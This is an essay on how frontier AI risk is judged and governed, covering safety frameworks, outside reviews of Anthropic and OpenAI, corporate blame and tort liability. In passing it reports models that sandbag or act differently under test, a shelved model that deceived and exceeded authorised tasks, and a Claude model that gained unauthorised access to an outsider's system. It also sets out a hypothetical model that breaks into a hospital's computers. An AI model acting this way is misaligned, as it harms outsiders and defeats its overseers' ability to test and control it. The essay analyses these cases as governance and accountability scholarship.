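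Under most of these rules, a good purpose is one condition among several. It can justify a somewhat larger risk or a faster review, but it doesn't excuse anyone from review or from using a safer method when one is available. The Trinity test is the main exception. The bomb's builders judged the danger themselves, in secret, and seem to have accepted it because the war was so important. Compton later said it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, but Germany had already been defeated by the time of the test.

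## How can outsiders test a claim that the risk is acceptable?

The people who judged the risk of the Trinity test worked in secret, so nobody outside could check their reasoning. Frontier developers publish hundreds of pages about the dangers of their models, which outsiders can use to ask whether the risk is as low as a developer says and whether the developer's conduct fits its mission. These questions are separate, because a company that sincerely puts its mission first might still misjudge a model, and one that cares only about money might happen to build a safe one.

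### From a capability test to a decision

A frontier safety framework is a company's written policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train, use or release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. Most follow roughly the same steps. The company picks a kind of harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and describes an ability that would make it much more likely, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. It tests each new model for that ability. If a model has it or comes close, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or better security against theft of the model. Then somebody decides whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead.

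A company also needs a risk acceptance criterion, a stated rule for deciding whether a risk is low enough to go ahead, because these steps don't settle how much risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company should state the largest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and then use that limit to work out which AI abilities call for which safeguards.

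Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people a year try to make a weapon that could kill thousands, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. A new model would raise each person's chance to 1 in 10,000. Without safeguards, it would add about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. If the company accepts an increase of no more than 0.01 points, its safeguards must stop the model from helping in about 99% of these attempts. If it accepts 0.1 points, 89% is enough. If the company says only that its safeguards are "strong", outsiders can't tell how much risk it has accepted.

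The company should also set its limit before it sees the test results, because otherwise it can choose a limit that its model meets. Kent proposed something similar for physics experiments.

### The European Union's acceptance step

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means harm on a large scale. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter sets out how to decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable:

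1. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above anything its model has reached.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why a model that passes is acceptably safe.
3. It applies the tiers with a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, for later improvements to the model, and for people getting round the safeguards.
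4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or expects that it soon won't, it must first fix the problem, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again.

The code thus requires a company to set its criterion first and base its decision on it. But the company chooses the tiers and the margin, and the code sets no numerical limits like those for reactors and aircraft, so two signatories could accept very different risks. Each must justify its choice to the EU's AI Office, which gives at least one outside body the chance to object.

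Under the code, a company can skip independent outside testing for a risk when its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risk the company has already found acceptable. The new model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the company knows of no other difference that is likely to raise the risk.

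This is sensible for small updates, just as an airline doesn't need to have an aircraft recertified after repainting it. However, a mistake about the reference model carries over to every model the company compares with it. Benchmarks are also a poor way to compare models that reach the top of the scale, because two models that both score 100% may have very different abilities.

### How good are the frameworks?

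Stelling and colleagues, who work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, rated the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

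| Part of the framework | Median company | All companies' best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and judging them | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing them | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies could improve most on governance, where they can borrow practices from older industries. Only Anthropic described in detail anything like an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Even the companies' best practices combined scored only 39% on analysing and judging risks, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do this well for frontier AI.

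Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Most also scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already thought of. For loss of control, they typically described research plans instead of safeguards. Phrases such as "may consider" left companies free to decide later whether to pause, and it was often unclear who could veto a decision. Several companies measured their risk against that of competitors.

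These scores measure written promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more or less than they write down, that scoring involves judgement, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. One of them, Siméon Campos, also led the proposal from which they took their criteria, so another team might have chosen different ones. Anthropic's score of 34% is not a measure of how safe the company is, but it suggests that an outsider who reads even the best framework can't predict what the company will do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

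More careful drafting wouldn't fix some of the problems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts these into three kinds: questions on which scientists don't agree, AI practices that conflict with established risk management, and accepted practices that companies don't carry out properly. A company can fix the third kind by itself, but however willing it is, it can't reliably estimate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence.

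Ziosi and colleagues also point out that international standards define risk in two ways. The general standard for organisations defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects, while the guide for safety standards defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Under the general definition, a company with a mission can count losing its lead to a rival as a risk and weigh that against a stranger's death. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition, which keeps the danger to other people separate from the company's aims.

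### Who should have to prove what?

A factory that wants to discharge a chemical into a river normally has to show that the chemical is safe, without waiting for people downstream to show that it is poisonous. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams before resigning, wants a similar rule for AI. His *Principles for the AGI Race* says that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". The developer should examine the harms to society as rigorously as the benefits, and people with no stake in the decision should review its case. He suggests that benefits slightly greater than the harms don't justify a risk, because the estimates may be wrong, though benefits ten times as large might.

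In the invented figures used earlier, a careful developer cuts the risk from its rivals by five percentage points and adds three of its own, so the reduction is only about 1.7 times the added risk. If the developer had misjudged its influence and cut the risk from its rivals by only two points, total risk would rise from 12% to 13%. A developer that relies on the mission argument therefore needs good evidence about its rivals as well as its own models. Saunders warns against racing "your own shadow", which means hurrying because of a competitor whose real progress nobody has checked.

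He ranks the evidence for safety in nine grades:

1. A mathematical proof that harm is impossible, which he thinks nobody can produce for AI.
2. A theory precise enough to calculate the risk, as in nuclear physics.
3. A safety case, meaning a structured argument that dangerous behaviour can't happen, which scientists broadly accept and tests support.
4. Extensive tests that try to bring out dangerous abilities and fail.
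5. A model that proved capable of danger, with a fix that deals with the underlying cause.
6. A similar model with only a patch for the particular behaviour, which he calls "unacceptably perilous" where catastrophe is possible.
7. An argument in which independent reviewers find serious holes.
8. An argument that no independent person has examined.
9. "Vibes", or people's impression that the model is probably fine.

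There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. It has most of the evidence, it chooses whether to go ahead, and it profits if things go well. If it wrongly holds a model back, it can usually release the model later, but it may not be able to undo a catastrophe.

The rule can also do harm. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny can object that no new technology would have passed such a test, and that patients die while companies collect evidence. Saunders openly fears the harms of acting more than the harms of not acting, and a ten-to-one margin would forbid some steps that, on the best estimate, make everyone safer. One answer is to make the burden depend on the model. A developer can often show fairly easily that a weak system can't do anything very dangerous, so the rule would add little work. Showing this gets much harder as models become more capable, but outsiders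 also have more to fear from those models.

### Why a test can miss the danger

Suppose a company gives a model 3,000 realistic tasks, and the model stays within its permissions every time. The company can then be 95% confident only that the model oversteps them less than about once in 1,000 tasks. If customers give the model 100 million tasks a day, it could still overstep them up to about 100,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the company would need about three billion tests without a failure.

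Even that calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. It may recognise a test and act differently, or it may hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers may also not know how to bring out an ability that customers find after months of use.

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, gives examples of more ordinary failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity perspective, says that models had become too capable for the company's best task-based tests for automated research to measure how much further they had improved. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses, including those involving chemical and biological weapons. Testing the model would not have revealed the gap, because the fault was in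 the safeguard.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had expected mistakes at least as bad as those Anthropic disclosed, but hadn't expected the company to admit to all of them. The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, and it is also a reason to doubt reassuring reports from companies that disclose less.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) has evaluated models from several frontier developers for years. Its 2026 work on Anthropic shows how much an outside review depends on what the reviewers can see.

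In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI systems that automate AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, questions and framing. That puts the February argument at about the seventh of Saunders's nine grades.

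In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report using only Anthropic's internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR looked much deeper into the pace of research. Anthropic gave it about 11 weeks of access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic had set itself a threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development.

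Anthropic wrote in its public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

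Describing a factor of 1.97 as "not yet" 2 was accurate, but readers needed to know how close the company was to the threshold of 2. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". By October, METR's own best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

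A model can speed up research without being dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for speeding up research. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. That was a legitimate reason, because Anthropic's policy counts an expected speed-up as well as an observed one, but outsiders still don't know whether the company should have reached the same conclusion in August.

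They also can't check METR's reasoning properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

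His second reason is a good one, since a method for speeding up AI development could endanger everybody. But the most important findings about automated research will usually be the ones rivals most want, so the same reason could justify keeping them secret every time. A regulator or a second team of evaluators could read the full version without publishing it. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

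METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, which protects its independence. But the companies it evaluates provide computing credits and access to their models, and they can refuse to invite it back. METR also hires from these companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR because he thought independent checks were needed. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he warns that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He wants minimum standards for safety frameworks and independent assessments of whether companies meet them. His experience inside Anthropic is useful to METR, but an evaluator that depends on AI companies for invitations and recruits cannot replace an inspector with a legal right to enter.

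### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026, but Reuters reported in late September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with keeping to tasks that people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

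This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a product, and the company told the public that its model had failed. But OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and interpreted the results. Outsiders don't know how narrowly earlier models passed or what the company changed before it released its next model.

OpenAI knows its models better than anyone else and can act within hours. These are good reasons to let it hold a model back, but they don't show that it should also have the final say on releasing one. An airline captain may refuse to take off if she thinks the aircraft is unsafe, but she can't certify the aircraft herself. Similarly, OpenAI could keep its power to block a release, but each release would also need approval from someone with no stake in it. When OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework, Saunders was uncomfortable that its chief executive could overrule the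 safety advisers. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can now halt a release, which is an improvement, but the committee is still part of the same organisation.

An outside veto would delay some good products, and reviewers might become too cautious because the public would blame them for an accident but not for a cure that came late. A deadline for each review would reduce the delay. Regulators could also exempt a model if its developer can show that the model lacks dangerous abilities.

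A veto over release would come too late for dangers that arise inside the company, as in the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic sped up its research with models it had not released. Outside reviewers would therefore need a say over how a company uses its most capable models internally, as well as over which models it releases.

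### Does the conduct fit the mission?

Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI accuse them of dropping promises, weakening laws and letting money influence their judgement.

Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed not to advance the frontier. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account did advance the frontier. Some employees have answered that holding back was never an explicit policy, only what the company was generally trying to do at the time. Without a written promise, outsiders can't determine whether Anthropic made the commitment.

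The record on written commitments is clearer. Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy included a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Later versions left this out, and critics found no mention of the change in the company's announcements. In May 2025, a week before releasing the first model that needed its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft of the model by employees who already had some access to the systems that process it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and was much more open about the change. Other companies have revised their promises too. Stelling and colleagues found several commitments that companies had weakened without a clear justification. Companies do learn from experience, but outsiders need a list of changes and reasons to tell whether a company revised a commitment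 because it had learned something or because it was backsliding.

Both companies also restricted what former employees could say. Saunders reports that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to take away equity they had already earned. OpenAI began to undo this only after the terms became public and it came under pressure. Anthropic used a similar clause in some severance agreements and dropped it in 2024, after OpenAI's became public. McCandlish said that such clauses conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company would not enforce them. He also regretted that some agreements were unclear about whether people could mention the agreements themselves. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, said that his explicitly forbade him to mention it. These agreements matter for safety because former staff are often the only people who can tell outsiders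 that a company's public account is wrong.

The charge about lobbying mostly concerns SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to write safety plans and let the state sue them over inadequate ones. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic asked for amendments and got most of them. It wanted the state to act only after a catastrophe or when one was imminent, and opposed a new agency with power to set safety rules. After the changes, Anthropic wrote a mildly favourable letter but didn't formally support the bill. The governor vetoed the bill.

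Anthropic argued that best practice in AI safety was still a matter of research and that fixed rules might soon be out of date. This is a serious argument, because Anthropic had found many ambiguities in its own policy the first time it applied it. But a company that says it must race because rivals are careless has a special reason to want rules that bind those rivals. Waiting for a catastrophe before enforcing such rules is also hard to reconcile with a warning that the first catastrophe may be the last. In 2025 Anthropic did endorse SB 53, a weaker California law that makes large developers publish their frameworks and fines them up to $1 million for each violation. Punishing companies for breaking their own frameworks may also encourage them to promise less.

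The financial conflict is the easiest to document. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $901 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $71 billion of that is due in the year ending September 2027, while the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. Revenue is growing fast enough that Anthropic may be able to pay, but a long slowdown would make this much harder.

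Anthropic replies that commercial success serves the mission, because only a company that succeeds can show others how to build carefully. That may be true, but the claim would suit the company just as well if it were false. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced its six-week pause. He had underestimated the company a little, though six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with its commitments.

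### Signs that a mission constrains a company

Hiring safety researchers and publishing long reports are compatible with a sincere mission, but they also suit an ordinary business that wants good staff and few lawsuits. Outsiders can learn more from things that an ordinary business has little reason to do:

- The company rules something out in advance and keeps to the rule when it becomes expensive. Anthropic's original promise to pause did not last long enough to pass this test. OpenAI's decision on Astra comes closer, though its framework leaves it a good deal of discretion.
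- When it weakens a commitment, it announces the change, gives its reasons and allows time for criticism before relying on the new version. Anthropic explained its change of February 2026, but its change of May 2025 came only a week before the release that it affected.
- It publishes facts that embarrass it before anyone else discovers them. Anthropic did this with the gap in its classifiers, but its August report was less candid about how close it was to its threshold.
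- It supports laws that would bind it as tightly as its rivals and that regulators could enforce before a disaster. This is an especially good test of a developer that blames the race, because such laws would remove its excuse.
- People who gain nothing from its success can see the evidence, publish their conclusions and stop a decision. METR saw most of what it asked for and published its main conclusions without most of the evidence behind them, but it had no power to stop anything.

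## What do the organisation and its staff answer for?

Suppose an AI company plans to test a new model for two more months. A rival announces that it will launch a similar model next week, so the company releases its own immediately. While carrying out a task for a customer, the model breaks into a hospital's computers and shuts them down, and three patients die. The skipped tests would probably have revealed the problem. The company says it released the model early to serve its mission, because waiting would have let a less careful developer take the lead.

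The hospital, which had no dealings with the company, will want to know who is to blame, what the company owed it before the release, and who should pay. The company's staff also have to decide whether they should work there.

### Can a company be to blame?

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can itself do wrong, so blaming it is not just a loose way of blaming the people who run it. His reason was that a company has its own way of making decisions, consisting of an organisational chart and rules for what counts as a company decision. One executive may have voted to release a model early because she feared a rival, and another because he wanted a bonus. But if keeping the lead counts as a reason for release under the company's rules, and the executives followed those rules, then on French's account the company released the model to keep its lead.

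In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit add that a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose three directors agree to release the model only if the rival is about to launch and the model is safe enough.

| | Is the rival about to launch? | Is the model safe enough? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
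| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the first two questions and follows the results, it will release a model that two of the three directors would have held back, and both can truthfully say they were against it. List and Pettit consider a group responsible if it faces a morally important choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls what it does. Frontier developers meet these conditions, since they write risk reports, debate them and sometimes shelve a model.

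A developer with a mission would find it especially awkward to deny that an organisation can itself be responsible for what it does. Anthropic calls its strategy a calculated bet, and if a company can make a bet, it can also be held responsible when the bet fails.

Critics object that a company can't feel guilt, so blaming it is like blaming a storm. Stephanie Collins replies in *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023) that an organisation is made up of its members and can be aware of its own wrongdoing through them. How the members should share the cost is a separate question, since a large fine might fall mostly on shareholders and junior staff who knew nothing about the release. Blaming the company doesn't clear the executives who chose to skip the tests.

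### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, it may be hard to find anyone who did enough to deserve much blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry's operator, but a manslaughter case against the company collapsed because prosecutors couldn't show that any one senior person was guilty enough. Pettit uses this case to argue for holding organisations responsible in their own right. Britain changed its law in 2007 to make it easier to convict companies of manslaughter.

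Something similar could happen in the hospital case. A tester describes strange behaviour in the appendix of a report, a manager cuts it to one line, and an executive who reads the line assumes somebody has dealt with it. The company can make this less likely by naming one person beforehand who must know about every serious warning and can stop a release.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

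David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026, thinks that new rules and laws won't be enough without a change of culture. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, because determined people can get round any set of rules. Rules won't be enough for the appendix either, since they can't make a busy executive curious about its contents. But a company's leaders also answer for a bad culture, because they decide whom to promote and which warnings to reward.

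### Does competition excuse the company?

Theories of business ethics give different answers in the hospital case. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that managers work for a company's owners and should make as much money for them as they can while obeying the law and ethical custom. On this shareholder theory, the early release was wrong only if it broke the law or fell below accepted standards, and laws and standards often lag behind new technology. Friedman made an exception for organisations set up for a charitable purpose, such as schools. The managers of a mission-led developer might use it to justify putting the mission before profit. However, the exception concerns what managers owe the owners, so it gives the hospital no extra protection.

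Under R. Edward Freeman's 1984 stakeholder theory, managers should consider everyone the company affects, including the patients. But there is no agreed way of weighing one group against another. The company can reply that it did consider the patients, and that billions of other people gain from having a careful developer in the lead. A company that counts all of humanity among its stakeholders can nearly always find enough gains to outweigh the harm to a few.

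Joseph Heath's market failures approach is stricter. He argues that society lets companies pursue profit because competition for customers usually makes people better off, by lowering prices or improving goods. This works only if firms bear their own costs. A factory that dumps its waste in a river can undercut its rivals without being any more efficient, because some of its costs fall on people downstream. So Heath thinks companies may compete hard but should not profit from market failures, such as pollution or customers' ignorance, or oppose regulation that corrects them.

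The company launched earlier by skipping two months of tests, and the hospital bore the consequences. Pressure from the rival explains the decision but doesn't excuse it, just as one factory dumping its waste doesn't excuse another for doing the same. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and found a similar split. The experts put most of the responsibility for AI risks on developers, governments and other bodies that set rules, but judged users and the public the most vulnerable to them.

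The company has two good replies. One is that a careful developer at the frontier also benefits outsiders, who pay nothing for it. If this benefit is real and larger than the harm, Heath's concern for efficiency might even favour the release. The other is that one firm's restraint may make things worse when its rivals show none. A careful company that bears all its costs while careless ones bear almost none may go out of business and leave the market to them. Both replies give the company a reason to want rules that bind everyone, but not a reason to leave the hospital to pay the bill.

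### What a developer still owes

In November 1905, a violent storm struck Duluth, Minnesota, just after a steamship had finished unloading at a dock. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through, while the waves threw it against the dock. The state's supreme court later held that the crew had acted prudently but that the ship's owner still had to pay $500 for the damage. By the same reasoning, a developer that is right to endanger outsiders may still owe them substantial compensation for any harm that results.

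A company should warn the outsiders it puts at risk, and the warning should reach people who can act on it. A hospital could prepare if it were told that a new model can break into common types of server, but a line about existential risk in a prospectus is little use to it. To give such warnings, a company has to know what its models are doing. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports that Anthropic announced in September that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outsider's system in January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, which was a serious effort, but the announcement came eight months after the break-in.

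Outsiders also need to know about near misses. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR, wants stricter reporting of both incidents and near misses, and more disclosure of how close companies are to building AI that improves itself. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for similar openness at a Senate hearing on 30 September.

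A developer must still take precautions, because the mission argument applies only to the danger the developer has to create to do its work. If staying at the frontier requires training a powerful model, that may justify the training, but it does not justify running the model in a badly configured test environment, which isn't necessary to keep up with a rival.

A developer that blames competition should support laws that would restrain both its competitors and itself. Anthropic's heads and many employees of its competitors took a step in this direction in July 2026, when they signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to slow AI development deliberately. Financial Express (2026) reports 1,386 signatories from frontier companies.

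Anthropic has also sent Congress a draft law, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. The law would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and admit outside evaluators. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model could foreseeably, and soon, cause harm through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its own escape. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, so a risk on the scale of the hospital case would not be enough.

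A rival bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict AI development by a company whose actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. Anthropic's bill gives companies more protection against politically motivated punishment by the government. But it would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, so supporting it is weaker evidence of good faith than supporting a law that only adds duties.

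The developer should also be ready to stop. A promise to stop is worth little if the company would go bankrupt after a month, so it needs cash reserves and contracts for chips and data centres that allow for a long delay. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith writes that he wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would leave the race if that became the right choice.

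### Negligence and strict liability

If the developer harms someone, it should compensate them. The relevant law is tort law, which covers wrongs that cause injury or loss. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort law America's default way of governing frontier AI.

Most claims against a developer would be for negligence. Keith (2026) writes in *Panel* that the victim generally has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises. Following common practice isn't a complete defence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it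 could have saved.

The judge, Learned Hand, later turned this idea into a formula. A precaution is required if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose two more months of tests would have cost the company $50 million and cut the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 2% to 0.5%. On average the tests would have prevented $75 million of harm, so skipping them was negligent. The company would want to count the danger from its rival as a reason not to wait, but it would need evidence of that danger.

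Courts usually look only at how carefully someone did something, and seldom at whether they should have done it at all. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the example of a driver who runs someone over. The court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. So if the company had finished all the usual tests and the model had still shut down the hospital, the hospital would probably lose its case, even if no sensible person would have built such a model.

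Strict liability removes this problem by making the company pay however careful it was. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon ones that create large risks even when people take care. If you blast rock with dynamite and a stone hits a neighbour, or your pet tiger bites her, you must pay. Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI the same way. This would suit the mission argument rather well, because strict liability lets a company that thinks its work is worth the danger go ahead, provided it pays for the damage.

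The comparison with dynamite may not hold. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that people understand how dynamite causes harm and can guard against it, while the dangers of AI are much harder to predict. A court might also think AI is too widely used to count as uncommon, although only a handful of companies train frontier models.

The economic objection is more serious. Weil argues that strict liability would slow AI down only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, which is when society should want caution. But this assumes that the company collects most of the benefits. If its model helps scientists cure a disease, most of the gain goes to patients and very little to the company. A developer that paid for all the harm and received only part of the benefit would hold back some models worth releasing.

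### What the new bills would change

Senator Josh Hawley used an example close to the hospital case at the September hearing. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wanted companies to pay if their agents crashed an emergency room, and complained that their message was "the end of the world, but don't blame us". He argued that a company can't call its product uncontrollable and also escape responsibility for what it does, though he didn't claim to know whether AI threatens humanity.

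| Bill | Main rule | Would it help the hospital? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Treats AI systems as products, so that people can sue over defective design, missing warnings and, in some cases, under strict liability | Probably, if the model counts as defective |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Makes developers liable, including under criminal law, if they know or should know that an agent can hack and don't add reasonable safeguards | Yes, if the company ignored signs of the danger |
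| Assembly Bill A5607 (New Jersey) | Applies strict product liability to chatbots and creates a duty to prevent injury to users | Less clear, because the patients were not users |

The descriptions of the bills come from Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* and Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026). Hawley's bill on agents is closer to negligence than to strict liability, since a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable under it, though he likes to say that if you break it, you pay for it, which sounds like strict liability.

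Outsiders are already trying to use existing law against AI developers. Stone (2026), in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, describes a case against xAI by a woman who says its chatbot turned photographs of her into sexual images at other people's request. She is suing only the company, not the people who typed the prompts. Her claims include negligence and strict liability, so the case may show how far a developer must answer to someone who never chose to use its product.

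### When nobody could pay

These laws work best for harms of moderate size. Suppose an AI system kills a million people and a court values each death at $10 million. The damages come to $10 trillion, more than six times the $1.5 trillion that people expected Anthropic to be worth at its flotation. A company of that size would be ruined after 150,000 deaths, and the other 850,000 would cost it nothing, so its financial incentive to take care stops growing beyond that point. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to bring or hear a case.

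Weil proposes collecting some of the money earlier. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, he wants courts to add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took. The break-in at Hugging Face might be such a case. How well the idea works depends on how many near misses there are for every real disaster. With 1,000 near misses for each $10 trillion catastrophe, the company would pay an extra $10 billion each time, which a large firm could manage. With only ten, it would pay an extra $1 trillion each time, which no insurer would cover.

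The method can't be extended to cover extinction. At $10 million a life, eight billion deaths would come to $80 quadrillion. If a company could pay at most $10 billion for each near miss, there would have to be about eight million near misses for every extinction for the payments to add up to that sum. An AI that waited until it was strong enough to take over might give no warning. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and experts disagree about that probability.

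Nuclear power has a similar gap. American law caps what reactor operators must pay after an accident, but as Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap doesn't limit the harm. Compensation is therefore a poor substitute for prevention in the worst cases. A developer that supports liability but opposes any power to stop it in advance leaves outsiders least protected against the dangers it says it fears most. Anthropic largely took this position on California's SB 1047 in 2024.

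### When are staff complicit?

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that other people or a group mainly commit. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single airman made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. Kutz thinks each was still accountable for it, because each intentionally took part in what the group was doing. On his view, an engineer who helped rush out the model can't excuse herself by saying somebody else would have done her job.

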